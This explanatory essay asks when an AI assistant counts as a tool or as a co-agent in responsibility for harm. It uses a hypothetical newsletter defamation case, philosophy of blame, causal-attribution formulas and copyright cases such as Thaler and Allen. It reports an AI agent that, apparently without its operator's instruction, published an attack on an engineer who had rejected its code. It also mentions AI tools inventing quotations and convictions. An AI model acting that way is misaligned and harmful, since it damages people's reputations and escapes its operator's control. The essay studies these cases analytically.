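# When an AI assistant counts as a tool and when as a co-agent in responsibility for harm

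## The question, the terms and a case to judge

An AI assistant is a system that produces text, images, code or actions at a person's request. Sometimes the result, such as a false accusation or a program that deletes the wrong files, does harm. Whoever deals with the harm, whether a judge, an editor or an employer, then has to decide if the assistant was a tool the person used to carry out their own action, or a co-agent whose own agency changes how responsibility for the harm is divided.

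The humans who share responsibility for harm usually hold one of three positions. The user makes the request, the deployer is the business that offers the assistant in its service, and the developer is the company that built the model. One firm can be both deployer and developer.

### Dana's newsletter

Suppose Dana publishes a newsletter, and one issue falsely reports that a caterer was convicted of a hygiene offence. Customers cancel, and the caterer loses $60,000. The case has three versions, and the harmful claim is the same in each.

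In the polishing version, Dana makes up the conviction herself, includes it in her draft and asks an assistant to improve the prose, which it does. In the drafting version, she asks the assistant for a critical profile of the caterer. The assistant invents the conviction, and Dana, who does not know that it is false, publishes the profile without checking. In the delegation version, she tells an AI agent, an assistant that can carry out a chain of actions without a person approving each one, to "deal with" the caterer. The agent researches, writes and posts the claim, and Dana sees none of it beforehand.

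Drafting and delegation both have close counterparts in events of early 2026. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had fabricated (*Editor's Note*, 2026). The article was about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code that an AI agent submitted to a widely used software library. The agent then published a long attack on him. In Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), the agent's anonymous operator denies having ordered the post or read it before it was published. The operator usually gave the agent only a few words of guidance, such as "respond how you want". The caterer's loss is realistic too. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a suit in which a Minnesota solar company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney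 general had sued the company.

### What "responsible" can mean

Two sensible people can name different parties as responsible for the caterer's loss and both be right, because the word covers several relations.

Causal responsibility, the least demanding kind, belongs to anyone or anything that helps bring about an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but that doesn't settle whether they deserve blame. In the drafting version, the false claim exists because the assistant generated it. In the polishing version, the assistant's part is smaller because Dana already had the lie and could have printed it in clumsier words. Still, the better prose may have persuaded a few more customers.

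Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an act or an outcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes it from merely causing harm with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of toxin, killing her colleagues. If she stumbled because of a fly in her eye, she only caused their deaths. If she belongs to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she is also to blame for them.

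A person is answerable when others can properly ask them to account for what they did and give their reasons, and they can be answerable without deserving blame. Kiener's 2024 paper *AI and Responsibility* illustrates this with Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would wrong the parents if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him, because they have a right to hear what happened and that he had taken care. Kiener holds that anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, even if they were not at fault. This is a minority view. Other theorists tie answerability to what an outcome reveals about a person's judgment, and an accident caused by bad luck reveals nothing about the driver's judgment.

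Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment for a harm. A person can be liable without being blameworthy. Under strict liability, proof that the defendant took every care makes no difference.

In the drafting version, these relations can apply to different parties. The assistant has causal responsibility because it generated the false claim, and so do Dana and the developer. Dana is the most natural person to blame, having printed an accusation of an offence without checking it. The developer may deserve no blame if its engineers did everything one could ask of them to reduce invented facts, but the caterer could still reasonably demand to know why the model produces false claims about convictions. If a company owns the newsletter, a court might make the company pay, even though Dana was the only person there who had read the profile. Responsibility was similarly spread across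 different parties in the Ars Technica affair. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* recounts that an AI tool generated the quotations, the editor-in-chief apologised on behalf of the site, and the site fired the reporter.

### When a person deserves blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition asks whether the person acted freely, with enough command over what they did. The knowledge condition asks whether they were aware of what they were doing. (Some lists are longer only because they count a causal connection separately.)

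In the polishing version, Dana clearly meets both the control and knowledge conditions. She knew that the conviction was false and how such a claim harms a caterer, and she chose to print it. The assistant did not reduce her control or knowledge.

The drafting version raises the question of what Dana knew. Philosophers have proposed four things that a person must be aware of to be responsible: the action under a fitting description, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. Dana knew that she was publishing a harsh profile but not that it contained a falsehood. The encyclopedia's example of this sort of ignorance is John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If his mistake was innocent, he has an excuse. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning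 sign above the button, most philosophers would say that he has no excuse, or at least not a full one. When Dana skipped the check, she committed what Holly Smith called a "benighting act", an earlier lapse that leaves a person unaware that what they do next is wrong.

But then Dana must be to blame for skipping it. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that she is only if she was consciously aware, at the time, that skipping it was wrong and might leave her ignorant of something important. On their view, a user who has never considered whether assistants make things up may well have an excuse, and so may many other careless people. Critics reply with the case of a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and gives the child the wrong food. The babysitter wasn't thinking of the allergy, but she still seems blameworthy. The critics have the stronger argument in Dana's case. Someone who knows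 nothing about language models can still know that a publisher checks an accusation before printing it, and a publisher who pleads ignorance of that rule is like a driver who runs a red light and pleads ignorance of what it means.

In the delegation version, Dana neither knows about the post nor controls it when it goes out. But a person can be responsible for harm without having control at the moment it happens. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He has no control at the moment of collision, but he is responsible because he drove knowing the risk. Dana took a comparable risk when she gave a vague and hostile instruction to a system that could publish.

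How far this applies to Dana depends on what she had to foresee. Some philosophers require foresight of the kind of event that occurred, here something like a false report of a conviction. Others require only that she could have foreseen harm to somebody. Since she ordered the agent to "deal with" a person, it is hard to deny that she could have foreseen some harm. Whether she could have foreseen a false report is arguable, and would depend on what she knew about the agent.

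### Agents that can deserve blame and agents that cannot

Could the assistant deserve some of the blame itself? That depends on what kind of agent it is, if it is one at all.

A minimal agent represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on both, but cannot deserve blame. Dogs and very young children are minimal agents. People generally think such children lack the abilities that moral responsibility requires. A moral agent, such as a normal adult, can grasp moral reasons and act on them, and so can deserve blame. An AI system that searches, drafts and posts in pursuit of a goal is at least a candidate for minimal agency under the functional conditions that philosophers of action set out.

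Moral agency is a much more demanding standard. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) finds two camps in the literature. Accommodating views allow that an AI system could in principle qualify if its functional organization were complex enough. Sceptical views hold that present systems fail because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models fail because responsibility requires an agent that owns its actions as commitments. A language model maps inputs to probable outputs, and on this account drawing one of them at random is not a choice. The Cambridge chapter argues instead that blame serves a purpose only if its target can feel it, and that current systems appear to feel nothing.

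The agent that attacked Shambaugh later posted an apology. A person who apologises accepts that someone has a claim against them and commits to acting differently. If Keshet is right, the agent produced the words of an apology without apologising. Good moral judgment in a model's output would not establish that it can bear responsibility either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to identify what is morally relevant and judge it appropriately, from the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. The paper also expresses doubt that current models have robust moral competence.

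The caterer's complaint depends on whether this assistant acted for moral reasons and can bear the consequences of having done wrong. The accommodating camp may be right about what systems are possible, but that does not show that this assistant meets either condition. It is safer to assume that today's assistants are minimal agents at most.

### The responsibility gap

If the assistant cannot deserve blame and the humans lacked control or knowledge, there may be a harm for which someone should be responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. This is called a responsibility gap, a term from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*.

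Matthias began with how responsibility is ordinarily assigned for machines. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because their rules can change while they are in use. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day, although nothing has broken, it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait, and a system that learns by trial and error will make some errors.

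Matthias argued that people can be responsible for a machine only if they control it, and can control it only if they can predict what it will do. In his view, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular situation, so neither can justly be held responsible for it. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

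*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to current AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who prompted the agent can predict what it will do, because it may depart from the prompt through misalignment, invented facts, or instructions that a third party has slipped into its input. The agent that attacked Shambaugh may have been even more like the elevator, because a text file defined its character and the default version of that file included an instruction for the agent to revise it as it ran.

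The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to control. The driver with epilepsy could not predict his seizure either. Someone who knowingly runs a recognisable kind of risk is still responsible even if they could not foresee the particular instance, and invented facts are a recognisable risk of language models. The Cambridge chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where the kind of harm was itself unforeseeable.

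Kiener denies the gap even there. On this view, everyone who contributes to a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, and with AI this usually means many people, including engineers, testers, interface designers, executives and users. A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, so any responsibility the developer bears does not reduce Dana's. AI therefore produces an abundance of responsibility, which is awkward because the caterer cannot call everyone to account and singling out a few would be arbitrary.

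Matthias counted people as responsible if they should be able to explain themselves or if they are fit targets for resentment and similar attitudes, and deliberately did not separate moral from legal responsibility. If we separate these kinds of responsibility, Matthias's and Kiener's positions are not so far apart. Kiener gives good grounds for thinking that somebody will usually be answerable. It does not follow that somebody is always blameworthy, and Kiener does not claim that it does. Kiener asks instead what need blame would still serve once people had a fair practice of answering to one another. An explanation would not replace the caterer's $60,000, so answering leaves at least one need unmet. Liability might meet that need, and it can be assigned without first finding someone to blame.

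### Two questions inside "tool or agent"

The question "Tool or agent?" conflates what the assistant is with what the humans are responsible for. It doesn't follow that Dana is less responsible if the assistant is an agent, or that she bears all the responsibility if it is a mere tool.

A guard dog is both an agent and an instrument, and an owner who sets it on a visitor is responsible for the bite. The Cambridge chapter gives a harder case, in which an officer arms a child soldier who then kills civilians. The child has far more agency than a dog, yet most people would still hold the officer responsible. Conversely, a person may not be to blame for harm that involves a mere tool. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a plain remote-controlled vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, and nobody is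 to blame. In another case, a soldier gives the order to fire on the wrong man because a defective drone supplied false information. The chapter suggests that most people would think him less responsible than if he had killed with an ordinary pistol, for reasons unrelated to whether the drone is an agent.

The humans' share of the blame in these cases depends on who had, or should have had, control and knowledge. The assistant's agency changes Dana's blame only if it deprived her of control or knowledge in a way she could not reasonably have guarded against, or if the assistant can bear some of the blame itself.

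Judging her case therefore has to begin with the record of what she typed, what the assistant added, and what she saw before publication, because the printed claim alone fits all three versions. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote its attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He thinks which of these happened hardly affects the danger such attacks pose to everyone else. It does make a good deal of difference to what the operator deserves.

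Once we have the record, we can apply the tests. Under copyright law, the question is whether Dana determined the words themselves or only the idea. Philosophers of action ask whether the output is her own act or a joint act with the assistant. On the extended-mind thesis, the assistant may have been so closely coupled to her that it was part of her thinking. Lawyers and philosophers devised these tests for different purposes, so the tests may give different answers. It makes sense only after applying them to divide responsibility among user, deployer and developer, and to settle who owes the caterer an explanation and who owes the money.

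## Establishing who determined what in the output

To find out who invented the conviction, an investigator has to establish what Dana typed, what the assistant returned, what she changed and how the text was published.

### What to collect

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what an investigator needs to explain a harm that involves an AI agent. Much of it is in the activity log. A full log includes the user's prompts, any web pages or files the model read, the reasoning it wrote before acting, and its replies and actions, all with timestamps. The investigator also needs the exact model version and settings, and a list of the tools the agent could use and whose credentials gave it access. Developers and deployers hold most of this, but the user may be the only one who knows which accounts and permissions she gave the agent.

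The model received other instructions besides Dana's prompts. Developers and deployers often add a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' messages alone could not have explained those replies. If Dana's newsletter service had instructed its assistant to make every profile as damaging as possible, the deployer would share in the aim of doing damage. The harmful claim can also come from an outside source. If the agent copied the conviction from a mistaken or malicious web page, neither Dana nor the model made it up, and a complete log would contain the page.

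*Log analysis*, a method for checking tests of AI agents, is one way to organize this material. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) separates a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs, and traces each item to the component that produced it. The components include the model and the scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools. The distinction matters in Dana's case because the deployer may have built the scaffold and the developer the model.

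An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output. It is good evidence of what text came before the post, but weaker evidence of why the agent posted.

When a person and an assistant work on the same file, the edit history has to identify who made each change. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed professional designers who shared a canvas with an AI agent. The agent in their first study, with ten designers, could not distinguish the designers' edits from its own and sometimes reversed them. They then built an agent that tracked edits and gave it to 12 designers, who worked at the same time as the agent in 33.73% of 255 turns. If Dana had deleted the conviction from a shared draft and the assistant had put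 it back, the finished file would look the same as if she had left it in.

### The four decisions

These findings are easier to judge if we sort them under four decisions. The aim is the purpose of the work. The harmful content is the part that does the damage, here the claim that the caterer has a conviction. The wording is how the text expresses that content, and the release is sharing the text with other people.

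| Decision | Polishing version | Drafting version | Delegation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Dana: to print the accusation | Dana: to print a critical profile | Dana, vaguely: to "deal with" the caterer |
| Harmful content | Dana | The assistant | The agent |
| Wording | Dana's draft, which the assistant rewrote | The assistant | The agent |
| Release | Dana, who knew the claim was false | Dana, who had not checked it | The agent, through access that Dana gave it |

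Polishing differs from drafting mainly in who supplied the harmful content, and drafting differs from delegation mainly in who released it. The assistant shaped the wording in all three cases. That hardly matters to the caterer, but it matters a great deal in copyright law, where officials treat prompts as evidence of authorship.

The entries sometimes need to be split. If Dana deliberately connected the agent to her publishing account, she gave it permission to post. If the deployer turned on automatic posting by default and mentioned it only in a settings menu, the deployer partly determined the release. In the delegation version, Dana chose the aim, but "deal with" could cover a complaint to a health inspector as well as a public attack, so her instruction determined much less of the output than her instruction in the polishing version did.

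Most of the record of the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh rests on the operator's word. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator said the project was a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. If, as he says, he neither ordered nor read the post, the agent supplied its content and wording. It had its own accounts, so it could release the post without him. He had also been rotating between several AI models, so without the logs it would be difficult to establish which one wrote the attack.

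### When the logs are missing

Providers may not keep logs for long. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If a caterer learns of the article two months later, the provider may no longer have the logs.

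Asking Dana is a poor substitute, even if she is honest, because she may misremember. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each idea, with a chatbot's help on both steps, one step or neither. A week later, they tried to identify where each idea and sentence had come from. Compared with work they had done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 86% lower when the idea was their own but the chatbot had helped with the sentence, and 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence themselves.

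Those figures are reductions in odds, so the share of correct answers fell by less. Someone who would be right 95 times in 100 has odds of 19 to 1, and cutting those odds by 95% leaves them right about 49 times in 100. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Inventing a criminal conviction is more memorable than listing ways to clean up the ocean, so the results may exaggerate how easily Dana could forget inventing one. They are a better guide to whether she would remember who supplied an ordinary detail in a long profile.

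Even if the chat is gone, the publishing platform may still have a record of which account posted the article and when, which could settle who released it. Saved drafts can help trace the content. If the conviction appears in a file from before Dana opened the assistant, she didn't get it from that conversation. An investigator can also give the same model version the same kind of request many times. If it sometimes invents convictions, it becomes more plausible that the assistant invented this one while drafting, but the experiment cannot establish what happened that day.

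Missing logs can fairly count against Dana if she deleted them after the caterer complained, but not if the provider removed them on its usual schedule. When two versions of events remain possible, the safest finding is whatever is true in both. If Dana pressed "publish", she either knew the accusation was false or had not checked it. That is enough to criticise her for publishing it, but not to conclude that she lied.

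### Counting causes

A complete record might also let us calculate how much each party contributed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1) for any cause of the outcome and 0 for anything else, where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

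In the drafting version, the false report appears only if Dana requests and prints the profile and the assistant invents the conviction. Take away either contribution and there is no false report. For both of them k is 0, so Dana scores 1 and the assistant scores 1. (The scores are not shares and need not add up to 1.)

Now suppose that Dana makes up the conviction and writes the newsletter by hand with her only pen. The newsletter would not exist without the pen, so the pen also scores 1. In the polishing version, Dana would have printed the accusation anyway, so the assistant scores 0 for its publication. A pen can therefore score higher than a language model. The score cannot distinguish an instrument from an agent, because it depends only on whether the outcome would have happened without the contribution.

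The number also depends on how we describe the situation. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy, whose rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock would have done so. Suzy scores 1 if we may imagine Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if we rule that out because he never misses. The same problem would arise if Dana had a second assistant open that would have invented the same conviction. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that such a score may have no meaning on its own and may serve only to rank events by causal relevance.

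Chockler and Halpern intend their degree of responsibility to cover only part of morality. They deliberately leave out intentions, and they define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

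Dana's result depends on whether we use what she believed or what she should have believed. If she assumed that the assistant never invented convictions, her degree of blame for printing a false conviction is 0. If she should have allowed a 20% chance that this accusation was false, her degree of blame is 0.2. The calculation includes something that matters to blame, but only because we put her knowledge into it, which nobody would try to do for the pen.

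### Dividing the total

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among the people who produced it together. To calculate it, we add the participants one at a time, record how much each one increases the total, and average those increases for each participant over every possible order.

If the harm in the drafting version has a value of 1, Dana and the assistant each produce 0 alone and 1 together. Whichever of them arrives second therefore adds the whole 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each a share of 1/2, or $30,000 of the caterer's loss. The indispensable pen would also get $30,000 if it replaced the assistant. In the polishing version, Dana would produce the harm without the assistant, so Dana's share is the whole loss.

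Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its agents. They argue that any division should meet three conditions, and only the Shapley value meets all three. The agents' shares must add up to the group's blame, and renaming the agents must not change their shares. Finally, if an agent adds more to the blame of every possible group in one scenario than in another, the agent's share must not be smaller in the first scenario.

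In the theory, a group's blame depends on how far its members could have made the outcome less likely, and at what cost. For example, when a committee of seven votes down a good bill, a member who could have switched her vote at a cost of 500 has a degree of blame of about 0.120, while one with the same beliefs but a cost of 2,000 has about 0.073. That seems right, since we expect more of people who could easily have done better. But the theory applies to agents, so anyone who uses it to divide blame between Dana and her assistant has already assumed that the assistant is an agent.

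There may also be no correct way to divide responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern mention David Cooper's analogy with a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient has a definite share of it. The drafting version is similar, because the critical profile does no harm without the invented conviction, and the invented conviction does no harm unless someone prints it. A court may still need to divide the damages, and Ferey and Dehez have found that Shapley values fit some existing case law on accidents in which one party's act affects the damage done by the next. A rule for splitting costs can be useful even if it doesn't show who deserves blame.

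*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual participants when outcomes depend partly on chance, as a language model's output usually does. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) argue that existing formulas for attributing responsibility tend to assign blame to whoever contributes most and leave out what each party should have known. They consider systems in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. If a human working alone would have avoided an error, they hold the AI responsible together with whoever designed the mechanism for flagging doubtful cases.

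In the drafting version, the rule would assign Dana no responsibility if she would not have invented a conviction herself. That can't be right, since she read the profile and published it. The rule suits decisions that bypass the human, which this one did not. It also assigns responsibility to the AI without first establishing that an AI can bear any.

### Measuring the share of content

A different approach is to measure how much of the text came from the user. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) does this with information theory, where less predictable text contains more information. A text that a model would produce with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so each additional bit means the text is half as likely.

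They calculate the information in the output twice, first without the user's input and then with it. The difference is the part that the input accounts for. Writing x for the input and y for the output, the human contribution is

I(x; y) / I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x).

Suppose the profile in Dana's newsletter carries 4,000 bits. Once the model has her input, 3,200 bits remain unexplained. Her input accounts for the other 800, so her contribution is 800/4,000, or 20%. The sentence about the conviction carries only 60 bits, or 1.5% of the total, but it is why customers canceled.

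Dana's 20% score measures her share of the content, not of the harm, and it doesn't show who supplied the sentence about the conviction. If her input included the conviction, it accounts for most of that sentence's 60 bits. If the assistant invented the conviction, those bits are among the 3,200 that her input does not account for. Her total could be 800 bits, and her score 20%, in either case.

The measure works reasonably well for its intended purpose. Xie and colleagues generated texts from 2,000 each of news articles, poems, patent abstracts and paper abstracts, giving the model inputs that ranged from a full text to polish to only a title or subject. Scores fell as the human input decreased. When people compared 1,500 pairs of texts, their judgments of which had more human input matched the scores 95.93% of the time, although the researchers had made the task easier by selecting pairs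 whose scores differed by more than 0.1. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one editing request scored 92.86% and one creative-writing request 16.14%. Dana's polishing version would probably also score higher than the drafting version.

For texts whose prompts are lost, Xie and colleagues also estimate the minimum information a human must have supplied, based on how hard the text would be for a model to produce unaided. A low estimate would not clear Dana, because she could have typed a lie that was easy to predict. They warn that their method measures information, not creativity or authorship, and it does not measure blame either.

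### How much control people keep in practice

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides large-scale evidence on the separate question of whether Dana's behaviour is typical. The study analysed 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool that uses a language model to classify conversations and gives researchers only aggregated results. The Stanford researchers designed most of the categories and interpreted the findings independently.

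They rated human control on a five-level scale, from the AI handling the task alone (H1) to minimal human input (H2), equal partnership (H3), a human leading while the AI assists (H4), and complete human involvement (H5). About 72% of the conversations they could rate were at H4, and 18.2% were at H1 or H2. Control varied greatly by task. H1 and H2 together accounted for 58.7% of conversations about making presentations but 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. Within nearly every kind of task, though, people ranged across the whole scale, so knowing that Dana asked for a newsletter profile would not tell us how much control she kept.

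The study also classified whether people used the output directly, tried to understand it, adapted it, criticised it or rejected it. Adapting was the most common response at every level of stakes. Direct use without changes fell from 21% of conversations about trivial, reversible tasks to 13% of those about high-stakes tasks, such as legal filings. That 13% is still about 2,500 conversations. Some of those users may have edited or checked the text after leaving the chat, which the researchers could not observe.

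These results are encouraging about how people work, but they are weaker evidence about control over harm. The classifier was instructed to choose H4 when the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". Dana could supply details over ten messages, which would meet that description, and still print a conviction she had never checked. The validation was also limited. The researchers compared the classifier's labels with their own on ten conversations per category, found 56% agreement, and revised the instructions until all the labels matched. They could not check its labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

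The sample also excludes Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so the 72% describes people using a chatbot, who normally have to do something with the text themselves. In the delegation version, Dana has also handed over that step.

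## What copyright decisions treat as using a tool

In the drafting version, Dana wrote a request and the assistant wrote the profile. Judges and copyright officials have long dealt with similar cases. Copyright normally belongs first to the author, so they have to decide whether a person who used a machine to produce a picture or text made it or only asked for it. Someone who doesn't get credit for a text may still be to blame for it, but the reasoning in these decisions is useful for judging when a machine counts as a tool.

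Copyright protects how a work expresses something but leaves its ideas and facts free for anyone to use. A rival newsletter could report the same conviction that Dana did, but it could not copy her paragraphs about it. Disputes about machines therefore tend to depend on expressive control, which means determining a work's particular words, shapes or sounds, and not only its idea.

### Cameras, printers and programmers

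Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in 1882, and a lithography company sold copies without his permission. The company argued that a photograph only reproduces what is in front of the lens, and so has no author. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author of this photograph because the camera had recorded his choices. He had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted.

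A photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in a lawsuit over AI art, discusses a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. A federal appeals court found that the photographer's copyright did not extend to the pose, the clothes or the church under a blue sky. Judges consider each element of a photograph separately and credit the photographer only with those that originated with him.

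Copyright decisions can treat a person as a tool, as they do a camera. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a series of maps and directed a printing firm in specific detail as it combined them. The court held that he could be the author because the printers only transcribed what he gave them. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. She was not an author because she had described what she wanted and the programmers had worked out how to write it. A builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings also lost a claim to authorship.

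The printers had as much agency as the programmers, but they were instruments because the customer had left them so little to decide. If the same reasoning applies to Dana, the assistant's nature matters less than what her instructions left open. An assistant that corrects her commas is in the printers' position, however intelligent it is, while one that writes a profile from a single line is in the programmers' position.

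In 1965, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, wrote that the crucial question was whether a work was basically one of human authorship, "with the computer merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed its expression. The Office still uses this formula. In 1978, CONTU, a national commission on copyright and new technology, described the computer, like a camera or a typewriter, as an inert instrument that works only when a person activates it. The commission concluded that the person who uses the computer is the author of the output.

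CONTU's comparison suited word processors but doesn't fit Dana's agent well, because nobody directed the agent to accuse the caterer. The commission assumed that a computer does only what a person directs it to do, so it had no reason to consider what follows when the computer produces most of the expression itself.

### Thaler and the machine named as author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, spent years trying to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks running through a stone archway. In his US application, he named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the claimant. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, he stated in the application that the work was created "autonomously by machine". In his court complaint, reprinted in the *Thaler Appendix to Appeal* (2024), he said that no natural person had contributed as a traditional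 author to the works he was trying to protect.

That concession decided the case because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Many of the Act's provisions make sense only if the author is human. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a widow or child can inherit certain rights, and an applicant must state the author's nationality or domicile. Thaler also argued that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges declined to consider that argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office.

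Thaler insisted that no human had authored the work, so the court never decided whether he had used a tool. As Cleary Gottlieb notes, it also did not say how much human input would make a user the author, or whether the creator of a generative model could be the author of its output. *Thaler* therefore does not establish that AI-assisted work has no copyright, though people sometimes cite it for that.

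Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, then asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether a work can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Abbott argued that originality was the only essential requirement. Thaler also warned that refusing protection to AI works would endanger copyright in photographs (IPWatchdog, *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too*, 2025). The comparison with photography would be stronger if Thaler had claimed some control over the picture, as Sarony did when he won by listing the choices he had made. Thaler's case depended on his having made no choices at the moment of creation.

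The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *The Final Word?*). The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

### Allen and the 624 prompts

Because of Thaler's concession, the court in his case did not decide whether a person who makes an image with an AI system can be its author. *Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question. Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney, which generates pictures from text. Unlike Thaler, he named himself as the author.

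According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Allen entered prompts at least 624 times to make the image, and each time Midjourney produced a grid of four possible images. He picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations on its style and composition, and chose one of those. He enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust details, and enlarged it again with a second AI program. His copyright application did not mention AI, but the prize had made national news, and an examiner asked what he had done.

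Allen refused to disclose the prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick. He told the Office only what kinds of things they covered, such as subject, tone, colour, composition, and style or era. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes to the picture if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He refused, so the lawsuit concerns the whole work.

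Allen's main argument, as Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* summarises it, is that he should have copyright just as people who use cameras and mobile phones do. The Office agrees that an author can use a machine and need not make the work by hand. But it replies that Sarony decided how Wilde would sit and where the light would fall, whereas Allen supplied a subject and a style and Midjourney determined how the picture would look. On the Office's account, Allen was like an art collector who gives a painter general directions, sends back several attempts and accepts the last one.

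The U.S. Copyright Office relies on Midjourney's documentation to show how little a prompt determines. According to that documentation, the system randomly fills in whatever users leave out, and a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. When someone asked for a happy white bunny with low ears, some of the rabbits had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers shaped like owls, with different shapes, shades and eyes. If the same prompt can produce twelve different pictures, a user who writes it has not chosen among them.

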